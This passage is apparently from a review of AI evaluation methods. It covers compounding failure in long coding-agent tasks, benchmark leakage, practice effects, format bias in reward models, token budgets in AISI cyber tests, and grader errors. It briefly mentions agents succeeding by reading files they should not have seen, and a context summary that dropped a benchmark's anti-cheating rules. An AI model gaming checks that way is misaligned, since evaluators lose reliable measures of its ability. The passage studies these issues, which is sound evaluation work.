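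An error that affects every stage matters more in longer tasks. If the true rate is 0.75 instead of 0.80, Γ is too high by 0.26 for four stages and by 1.29 for twenty. So a small advantage at each checkpoint could create most of the residual in the original example if the task were long enough.

Very long tasks are also a problem because their predicted success rates can be close to zero. An agent that completes each of twenty stages 80% of the time has a predicted success rate of 1.2%. In 50 runs of the whole task, it has a 56% chance of never succeeding even if the prediction is exactly right. Fifty failures would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether long tasks cause extra trouble, and Γ would be infinite. Peng and colleagues recommend choosing tasks with predictions well away from zero and reporting partial progress as well as complete successes.

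The paper contains no new experiments. It compares the proposal with nine earlier studies, none of which carries out the whole procedure. Several measured success on separate stages or changed the agent's history, but none checked whether its conclusion would hold if the checkpoints were chosen differently.

### Building on correct code or on the agent's own

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains of related bugs. In one mode, the agent started each bug from code that included the developers' correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In another, it started from the code it had produced itself, with a new conversation for each bug. Across seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from correct code and 36.5% when starting from their own code.

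The bugs later in a chain weren't harder in themselves. When agents started from correct code, their average success rate across models rose from 55% on the first bug to 63% on the second and 65% on the third. It fell from 56% to 35% and then 22% when they had to build on their own code.

The horizon residual is much smaller than these figures suggest. Peng and colleagues point out that the study doesn't combine its stage results into a prediction for the chain, but its results table has the necessary number. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from correct code. This is already a product baseline, with the stage results multiplied within each chain. Working from their own code, agents completed 17.0% of chains, so Γ = ln(20.0/17.0) ≈ 0.16. With 100 chains, the standard error for a single model and setting is about 4 percentage points, but the direction was fairly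 consistent. Agents completed fewer chains from their own code in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and setting, the same number in two and more in two.

The two measures differ because a chain fails as soon as the agent misses one bug. If that mistake makes the next two bugs unsolvable, the success rate per bug falls further, but the chain has already failed. For this reason, Jin and colleagues consider success on whole chains less informative. Evaluators can use both measures to see that these agents completed chains almost as often as their separate results predicted, but did far worse on the remaining bugs after a mistake.

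Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs, in the setting that kept the full conversation about each bug. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Some of these failures may have been due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug once can fail on a second attempt from the same code. Where the researchers could trace the failure to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier. In one project, GPT-5.5 changed two of the seven files that a fix required, and the tests for the next bug would not load. Letting agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next barely helped, with an average success rate of 36.9%.

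The size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half the bugs when starting from correct code, so the 58.9% may be too high for ordinary chains. The breakdowns by data source and by the age of the bug show drops of 2 to 11 points, and the paper doesn't explain why the overall drop is 22.

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on larger pieces of work. They divided the development of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each changing 27 files on average. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the project's real code, but the best score was 38.03% when they had to continue from their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

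These scores combine recall, the share of required tests that the agent made pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. An agent that fixed all 17 required tests but broke 17 others would score 68% without completing the milestone, so an evaluator can't multiply the scores as if they were success rates. Agents building on their own code fully completed at most 13.37% of milestones. Over time, they kept adding required features at a nearly constant rate but stopped getting better at preserving existing ones. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the errors, so one uncorrected mistake could lower the scores of several milestones.

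Agents scored lower on milestones that depended on a longer chain of earlier work. Peng and colleagues suggest comparing a set of independent repairs with a sequence in which each change builds on the last, such as a database change followed by changes to the programs that use it. The comparison is meant to separate the effect of dependence from the effect of the amount of work. The stages should be equally difficult when the agent attempts them separately.

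### Errors in the agent's history

The conversation can also make later stages harder, either because it is long or because it contains mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. With 99% accuracy on every turn, it would have had an 86% chance.

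The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than in the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length had almost no effect, but errors in the history still lowered accuracy.

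Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each new answer without referring to the old ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that errors in the history can cause more errors, but it only weakly supports this as the reason current reasoning agents fail. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled the same effect. They had no controlled comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

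On very long tasks, an agent's history often becomes too long to fit in the model's input. The scaffold (the prompts, tools and control program around the model) then replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of agent and model on 20 software projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. On one scaffold, none of the 71 runs with compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those without it.

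If compaction made no difference and the runs were independent, zero successes in 71 runs would have a probability of about 0.1%. But compaction happens only when a run gets long, and runs often get long because the agent is stuck. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) avoids this problem by varying how early compaction begins. On three other benchmarks, changing the starting point had no measurable effect on the two models with room for a million tokens (word fragments) of input. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has less room, did worse with earlier compaction on one benchmark and, less clearly, on another. So compaction is probably more a sign that a run is failing than the main cause of the failure, at least for models with room for long inputs. It can still do damage that success rates don't show. On one benchmark, the first summary left out about a third of the rules against cheating.

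### What the agent starts with

An agent's success rate on a stage depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested this by changing only the starting code. Instead of a clean copy of the project, the agent received the work of another agent that had declared the same task finished although its code still failed hidden tests. In the 165 cases from DeepSWE, one of the paper's two benchmarks, the typical unfinished solution already passed 98.4% of the tests. Yet success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points compared with a clean start, and the ranking of the five models reversed. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests were still failing at the end, because the agents had accepted the earlier work instead of checking it against the request.

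Each arrangement is suited to a different question. In the one used by *No Reset* (2026), the agent gets the project's real code for each new task but keeps its conversation and its own notes.

| Arrangement | Code at the start of a stage | Earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, correct code | Developers' earlier fixes | Removed |
| Jin and colleagues, own code | Agent's earlier changes | Removed |
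| Jin and colleagues, own code with memory | Agent's earlier changes | Kept |
| *No Reset* | Project's real code | Kept |
| Li and colleagues | Another agent's failed attempt | Removed |

An evaluator who wants to know whether a long conversation hurts the agent should change the conversation and keep the code the same. If the baseline has both clean code and a new conversation, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the code from that of the conversation. To predict success in ordinary use, checkpoints with a realistically long conversation may be better than clean ones.

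Clean checkpoints can also give the agent information it would otherwise have to find. For example, an instruction to repair the date parser reveals where the fault is, while in the full task the agent might have spent most of its effort locating it. Code from the developers' solution may also show how they intended the later parts to work. This could be one reason agents starting from correct code succeeded more often later in the chains in Jin and colleagues' study. *No Reset* reduces the risk of leaks by deleting the project's version history and other files that could reveal the solution, and by cutting off internet access. Peng and colleagues recommend testing agents both with and without a description of each stage.

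Separate stages may also have a larger total budget than the uninterrupted run. If the agent has 30 minutes for each of the four repairs, the prediction reflects two hours of work. An uninterrupted run limited to 30 minutes would fall short of that prediction simply because it had less time. Even with two hours for the whole task, the agent could spend 90 minutes on the first repair, which the separate tests don't allow. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report results with equal budgets per stage and, where possible, with equal total budgets.

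An agent may complete the first stage in a valid way that differs from the developers' solution, while the checkpoint for the second stage assumes the developers' version. The product of the stages' success rates then combines rates that could never occur in the same run. If the agent can retry a stage or choose between several routes, a simple product doesn't describe the task, and the evaluator needs to simulate how the agent moves between states. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* adds that predictions from prepared states can fail when separate attempts share a hidden cause or when the agent improves from one attempt to the next.

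### Requiring the same sign from every baseline

Because several choices of checkpoint may be reasonable, Peng and colleagues propose that evaluators declare a set of choices before running the whole task and calculate Γ for each. A finding counts as robust only if Γ has the same sign for every choice in the set. Otherwise, evaluators should report the range of Γ values and draw no conclusion about whether the agent did better or worse than expected.

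Suppose the agent completes each of the four repairs 80% of the time when the checkpoint describes the fault, and 70% of the time when it doesn't. The predictions for the whole task are then 41% and 24%. If the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time, Γ is 1.41 or 0.88, so there is a shortfall under both baselines. If it completes the task 30% of the time, Γ is 0.31 or −0.22, so whether the result looks like a hidden failure or an unexpected strength depends on the baseline.

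The rule is weak when the baselines share an assumption. Checkpoints that all reveal the same information will tend to give results with the same sign, even if that information creates the entire residual. One badly chosen checkpoint can also overturn a sound finding, so the evaluator has to justify each one in advance. The results could also share a sign by chance, because every Γ uses the same runs of the whole task. If those runs happened to go badly, every baseline will show a shortfall.

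Peng and colleagues write that it would count against their proposal if the sign often changed between reasonable checkpoints and nobody could find grounds for preferring some of them, if compatible checkpoints took too many resources to build, or if the residual added nothing to a simple comparison of clean and inherited code. Jin and colleagues' data are mildly encouraging on the last point, since the simple comparison shows a drop of 22 points per bug while the residual for whole chains is close to zero.

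## Experiments that remove the effects of leaked questions, test practice, format and budget

In the experiments with coding agents, researchers changed the code an agent started from and kept the task the same. Evaluators can test other known causes of high scores in a similar way. To find out how much leaked questions helped a model, for example, they can test it on new questions of the same kind and use that score as the baseline. This lets them measure the effect instead of guessing its size, but the experiment depends on its own assumptions. If the new questions are harder than the old ones, evaluators will mistake real ability for the effect of leaks.

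### Leaked questions

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so many researchers suspected that models had seen the problems or close copies of them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a matching test of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. A model's score on GSM1k is the baseline, and its extra points on GSM8K are the residual.

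The researchers asked for GSM1k to have the same mix of short and long solutions as GSM8K, and discarded some problems so that the answers were similar in size too. They then checked whether the two tests were alike. People who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both.

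Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K's problems also tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorised text probably explains only part of the gap.

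This baseline assumes that the two tests are equally hard. The comparison with human solvers gives only rough support for this, because the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4 if the two sets of results are independent. Several Claude models did better on GSM1k, which is consistent with the human results suggesting that it may be slightly easier. If it is, the gap understates the effect of leaks for every model. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, and once it is published, its questions can leak too.

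*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) doesn't require the two benchmarks to be equally difficult. It uses a group of reference models to convert a score on one benchmark into an expected score on the other. Suppose a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. ConStat finds how that score ranks among the reference models, then looks up the score with the same rank on the original benchmark, using a smooth curve to fill the gaps between models. In the paper's illustration, the expected score is 37% and the model scored 72%, so the excess is 35 points. To estimate the uncertainty, ConStat repeats the calculation with random samples of both the questions and the reference models, so the estimate includes error in the baseline as well as in the score. Dekoninck and colleagues criticise GSM1k for lacking a statistical test of this kind, and argue that small differences between the twin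 benchmarks could explain part of its gaps.

ConStat was tested on 61 models deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. Each model was trained on half of a benchmark, and its advantage on that half over the other half gave the true effect. When the reference was a set of new questions, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 models, and its estimates followed the true effects closely (R² = 0.94). Using reworded versions of the original questions as the reference was a weaker test, because a model that has memorised a problem can often still solve it in different words. Among the models detected with reworded GSM8K questions, the excess was on average 2.28 times as large when measured against new questions.

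The choice of reference benchmark can matter more than the statistics. For example, Phi-2 scored 6 points higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k. ConStat found no significant excess in its GSM8K score relative to new problems that GPT-4 Turbo had written in the same style, but an excess of 36 points relative to MathQA, another maths benchmark. Models had to answer MathQA's multiple-choice questions immediately, whereas they could write out their reasoning on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Phi-2's training had made it good at written reasoning, which it could not use on MathQA. Subtracting all 36 points from Phi-2's GSM8K score of 59% would probably discount a lot of real ability.

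ConStat can also remove too little, because it measures contamination only relative to the reference models. If leaks raised every reference model's score by 5 points and the tested model's by 8, ConStat would measure an excess of only 3. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for contamination in the reference models by testing each one against the others. They dropped Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from the reference group after finding an excess of 8.3 points on GSM8K, consistent with the gaps Zhang and colleagues had found in the Mistral family. But this check cannot detect a leak that raised every model's score equally.

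Developers can look for leaks directly in their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can find leaks before training starts, but it covers only the data the developer examines and doesn't measure how much an overlap raises the score. A strong model may gain nothing from having seen a problem it could have solved anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, since the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Deleting every leaked question from a test, or counting them all as wrong, could therefore understate a model's ability.

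### Practice on the type of task

Developers can prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the questions. They may train it on thousands of other multiple-choice questions, or choose training data because it raises benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and regards it as legitimate, but argues that it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it. The paper proposes giving every model the same practice before the test.

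They compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To allow for differences in training compute, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the score expected from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point on the log scale at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average advantage at equal compute, or their average residual. Before the extra practice it was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

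The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. To check the method, the researchers deliberately created a difference by giving extra practice only to copies of the older models. Giving both groups equal practice removed that difference too.

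| Comparison | Difference before equal practice | Size of the difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 |

The adjustment assumes that enough extra training eliminates any advantage from earlier practice. If the training is too short, models with earlier practice keep part of their advantage, and the evaluator removes too little of the effect of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the fact that the older models caught up as evidence that the training was long enough.

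The scores might also be equal because the extra training harmed the newer models. Accuracy did fall at the standard learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for Qwen 2 and four other models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. When they gave each newer model its best rate for MMLU and left the older ones at the standard settings, the two groups still differed by only half a point. The evidence on GSM8K is less precise. In a separate causal analysis, the newer models' estimated advantage from anything other than practice was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real improvement of 5 or 6 points could have gone undetected.

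Equal practice may also remove real differences in ability. Training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems can teach a model maths as well as the style of the test. If a newer model was better because its developer had already taught it more maths, giving the other models the same training removes that advantage from the comparison, although anyone using the original models would notice it. The adjusted result is therefore a good baseline for judging whether newer models learn more from the same compute, but a poor one for judging which model can do more today. The extra training also made abilities appear in much smaller models, which is relevant to the debate over whether abilities appear suddenly.

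The result of this method can depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a 500-question maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. In their alternative, the model first practises on a single question with a known answer, then on the test's questions without their answers. For each question it writes 32 responses, and the training rewards those that agree with the most common answer. Accuracy then varied by less than one point depending on the choice of the first question.

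Wang and Heckel gave this practice to a 7-billion-parameter maths model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason. In the published results, those versions scored on average 27 points higher than the original. After equal practice the gap nearly vanished, which suggests that much of the reported improvement in reasoning came from familiarity with the tests. One version, trained on answers from the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept a clear lead, so its training seems to have added something that practice could not.

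Some of the narrowing may come from other differences between the tests. The scores before practice came from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice in their own setup. For one pair of Llama models, the gap fell from 49.4 points to 5.8, mostly because the original model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, but also because the further-trained version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Wang and Heckel also limited responses to 3,072 tokens on this test, which could hide an advantage that appears only when a model reasons for longer.

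Models that train on a test's own questions may simply adapt to those questions, so Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The results were almost the same. The larger weakness is that the method rewards the most common answer, which assumes that the model is often right to begin with. On a test of medical diagnosis, a model that skipped the question with a known answer learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. With both steps, practice improved scores on the same test, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Its low original score would have suggested a lack of medical knowledge, but much of the problem was unfamiliarity with the task.

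### Format

To measure the effect of format, an evaluator can ask the same questions in two ways. ARC tests science and HellaSwag tests common sense, and evaluators usually score both by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each possible answer. With this scoring, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no significant advantage for newer models. When they listed the options and asked for a letter, the usual format for MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the lead more likely reflects skill with multiple choice. On MMLU, switching to scoring the text of the answers reduced the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

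That method assumes that both formats test the same knowledge equally well. It also requires the evaluator to run the test again. When only the scores are available, evaluators often estimate the effect of format statistically and subtract it, which is called residualization. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score for quality plus a bonus of b points if it contains comments:

score = quality + b × comments

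Here "comments" is 1 for answers with comments and 0 for answers without. Regressing the scores on comments estimates b + d, where d is the average quality of answers with comments minus that of answers without. If the bonus is 2 points and the two groups are equally good, the adjustment correctly subtracts 2 points. If commented answers are 3 points better, it subtracts 5 and so removes 3 points of real quality. If they are 2 points worse, the estimate is zero and the whole bonus remains. In all three cases, the adjusted scores are uncorrelated with comments, so checking that correlation cannot show whether the subtraction was right.

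Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, created a case where d was zero. They tested a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, on solutions to 353 short programming problems. Each problem had a correct solution and one with a single deliberate bug, both with and without added comments. They ran every version to confirm that comments did not change whether it passed the tests. They predicted each score from features such as length and comment style, using a regression fitted on other problems, and subtracted the prediction from the score.

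| Average effect on the reward | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct instead of buggy, no comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct instead of buggy, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

Before the adjustment, adding comments to buggy code raised its reward almost as much as fixing the bug. Subtraction reduced both effects of comments by about 0.12 but changed the margins between correct and buggy code by less than 0.01. The remaining effects were not significantly different from zero, but their confidence intervals were wide, so Weon and Kang conclude only that the effects became smaller.

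The adjustment mainly removed the reward model's preference for commented code and did not make it much better at recognising correct code. The rate at which it chose the correct solution rose from 50.7% to 58.6% when only the buggy solution had comments, but fell from 61.5% to 55.0% when only the correct one did.

Even in this favourable case, the correction depended on choosing the right features. The reward model gave higher scores for explanatory text at the start of a program but lower scores for a single bare comment line. Correcting only for length increased the effect of the explanatory text on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. The full correction also did not work reliably on new styles of comment. It overcorrected for one of the three styles the researchers had held back, reduced the effect of another and worsened the effect of the third.

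Outside such designed experiments, format and quality usually go together. Weon and Kang also adjusted a model that picks out the sentence answering a question. Words shared with the question are a superficial feature, but they are also a useful clue, because a sentence with many of them is more likely to contain the answer. On all the data, the chance that a correct sentence scored higher than an incorrect one fell from 93.2% to 83.6% after subtraction. On the cases where superficial features pointed to the wrong answer, it rose from 70.6% to 88.2%. Removing superficial features is likely to help on cases selected because those features mislead, so an evaluator who reported only those cases would present a score that had worsened overall as an improved one.

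Weon and Kang had set thresholds for when to try subtraction, but in a simulation, subtraction did just as much damage in some settings that had passed every check beforehand. They therefore recommend reporting an adjusted score beside the original, never in place of it. Some newer judges may not need the adjustment. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge in another sentence-selection test, superficial features explained only 3% of the variation in scores, compared with 31% for an older model. Weon and Kang tested newer judges in only four settings, so this may not be true in general.

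### Budget, attempts and scaffold

Agents can spend very different amounts of computation on the same task, so a comparison is fair only if the evaluator controls this amount. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their time horizons in cybersecurity. The tasks require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that, because of the limit and the simple scaffold, its results understate what models can do. But the limit and scaffold make results comparable across years, and without the limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

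AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, reports that the best models have an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. This sevenfold increase equals 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months under the lower limit, so a model tested with 50 million tokens would appear about 13 months ahead of that trend because of its larger budget alone.

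AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so an evaluator can't correct for unequal budgets by adding the same number of points for every model. In AISI's cyber tests, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of points each time the number of tokens doubles. Suppose each doubling adds 3 points for older models and 5 for a new one. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is 4.3 doublings, so an evaluator using the older models' rate would raise the baseline by 13 points, while the new model would gain 22. The remaining 9 points would stay in the residual because of an interaction between the budget and the model, like the one between budget and data described earlier.

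Testing every model at the same budget avoids this correction, but the result then depends on the budget the evaluator chooses. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4 months at the lower budget, they would double every 2.5 months at the higher one.

A low token limit can also hide real ability, mainly on long tasks, which need more tokens. Under the 2.5-million limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest cyber tasks, and once AISI removed the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. In AISI's joint study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI therefore recommends testing at several budgets and reporting the whole curve. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, the score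 is only a lower bound. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so an evaluator cannot apply a correction from cybersecurity to medicine.

Evaluators also have to match the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If any success counts as solving the task, a model given ten attempts will seem far better than an equally able model given one. Averaging over attempts removes that advantage, and extra attempts then only make the estimate more precise.

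AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated attack on a company network. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. Budget and number of attempts cannot explain this difference, because both were the same for the two models. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three attempts. Some of the older models had only five attempts beyond 10 million tokens, so their results at high budgets are less certain. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the gap could be different with a larger budget.

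Two models given the same number of tokens can differ in computation and cost, because models divide text into tokens differently and a larger model uses more computation for each one. Irregular proposes comparing the cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Evaluators could also try to convert between compute used in training and compute used while answering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much while answering to make up for it. But larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, so the rate varies by task and a single conversion rate would introduce its own errors.

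The scaffold creates a similar problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used the same scaffold for every model, allowing up to 999 answers per run and summarising older messages once the conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens. The researchers chose that threshold to suit the models with the smallest context windows, 200,000 tokens. Models with larger windows had to work from a summary just as early, so the comparison may remove an advantage they would have in ordinary use. The compaction experiments described earlier suggest that this loss is small.

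Letting each developer use its best scaffold would avoid that handicap, but a high score could then come from the scaffold instead of the model. AISI and Irregular could not measure exactly how much each contributed to their results. Newer models gained more from large budgets even with the same type of scaffold, which is evidence that the model matters. But that scaffold may also have suited the newer models better.

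### Causes that overlap

An evaluator who subtracts the effect of each cause separately may subtract the same points more than once. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU. Giving both groups equal practice removed nearly all of that lead, and so did changing the format, because the newer models had mostly practised the multiple-choice format. If the evaluator subtracted about 7 points for practice and another 6 for format, the newer models would appear 6 points worse than the older ones.

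As with interacting causes, the remedy is to test the combinations, here with and without equal practice in both formats. Each additional cause doubles the number of combinations, and tests with large budgets are the most expensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, which is affordable for one attempt but adds up over many tasks, repeated attempts and models.

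## Inspecting the answers behind a residual

A residual can also be wrong because the observed score is wrong. A checker may reject a correct answer, or accept one that the model reached without doing the task. In an error analysis, the evaluator looks for such cases by reading individual answers and sorting the successes and failures by cause, then recalculates the residual without those that don't reflect the ability being measured.

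With agents, the evaluator has to read logs that can run to thousands of steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that the log also include what the grader received, its scoring rules and its decision. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses logs from 40 cybersecurity challenges to check whether the evaluation worked as intended.

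### Regrading a 5-point residual

Suppose known causes predict that a model will solve 60% of 200 questions, but it solves 130, or 65%. An evaluator reads all 200 answers and finds that 8 of the 70 failures are correct answers that the checker rejected. Another 12 of the 130 successes don't reflect the ability being tested, because the checker accepted a wrong answer or the model found the solution in a file it shouldn't have seen.

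| Answers checked | Corrected score | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | +5 |
| Failures only | 69% | +9 |
| Successes only | 59% | −1 |
| Both | 63% | +3 |

The 3-point residual may change again, because the same checker scored the older models used to set the baseline. If inspecting their answers in the same way raised their scores by 4 points on average, the residual would be −1. If it lowered their scores by 3 points, the residual would be +6.

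### Checkers and reference answers

Some checkers are far less reliable than others. Peng and colleagues cite an audit by Huang and colleagues in which an AI judge reviewed graded runs of coding agents. The judge disagreed with the automatic checker in 1.4% of cases when people had written the checker for the benchmark, and in 32.4% when the benchmark reused tests from the original software project. A project's own tests can reject a valid solution that differs from the developers' version.

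The effect on a residual depends on which answers the checker gets wrong. Let t be a model's true success rate, a the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

score = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

If a and b are the same for every model, the measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. Suppose every disagreement in the audit was the checker's mistake, and the checker misjudged right and wrong solutions at the same rate. A true gap of 10 points would then appear as 9.7 points with the purpose-written checkers and only 3.5 with the inherited tests. The judge also makes mistakes, so the true figures are uncertain.

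A checker whose error rate varies between models can create a residual where there is no difference in ability. If a model's true success rate is 70% and the checker rejects 15% of its correct answers, compared with 10% for other models, its score is 3.5 points lower than it would be at the other models' rejection rate. Peng and colleagues warn that errors at the higher rate in the audit could exceed a small residual.

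Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found a much larger effect. PHYBench, one of the six physics benchmarks they audited, uses a program to compare each answer with a reference formula. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on it and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. After the researchers removed 13 faulty questions and used a language model as the grader, the scores were 90.2% and 89.9%, so GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent 20-point deficit disappeared. In one case, the original program had given no credit for P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

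In four of the audits, physicists reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed according to the original graders. They sorted the failures into three groups:

| Cause of the failure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| Model was wrong | 12 |

The last figure is less certain than it looks. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56. In 34 of these, they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader, but in the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. A third review settled each dispute. Both reviewers also saw a preliminary review by an AI, which could have led them to the same mistake.

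Even specialists make errors in reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from researchers and at first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. The team then consulted the contributors of those problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each problem was worth 2 percentage points, so a handful of corrections could create or remove a residual of 5 to 10 points. The team also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and adjusted the grading key to accept the conventions the models had used.

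Most of the answers in *TheoPhysEval* are numbers that are hard to guess, so a model is unlikely to match an incorrect reference answer by chance. But some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a tool's mistake ended up in the reference answer and the tested model made the same mistake, the model's answer would still count as a success.

### Maximum scores below 100%

Faulty questions also lower a benchmark's ceiling. If a tenth of the questions have no valid answer, a model that scores 88% is only 2 points below the maximum.

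Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adjusts the scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks for this reason. In CyberGym, a model has to crash a program using a described weakness. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so it set the maximum at 95%. In ExploitGym, a model has to use a weakness to run its own code, but the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the 898 weaknesses allow this. Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%, or about 584 weaknesses, and divided each model's successes by that number.

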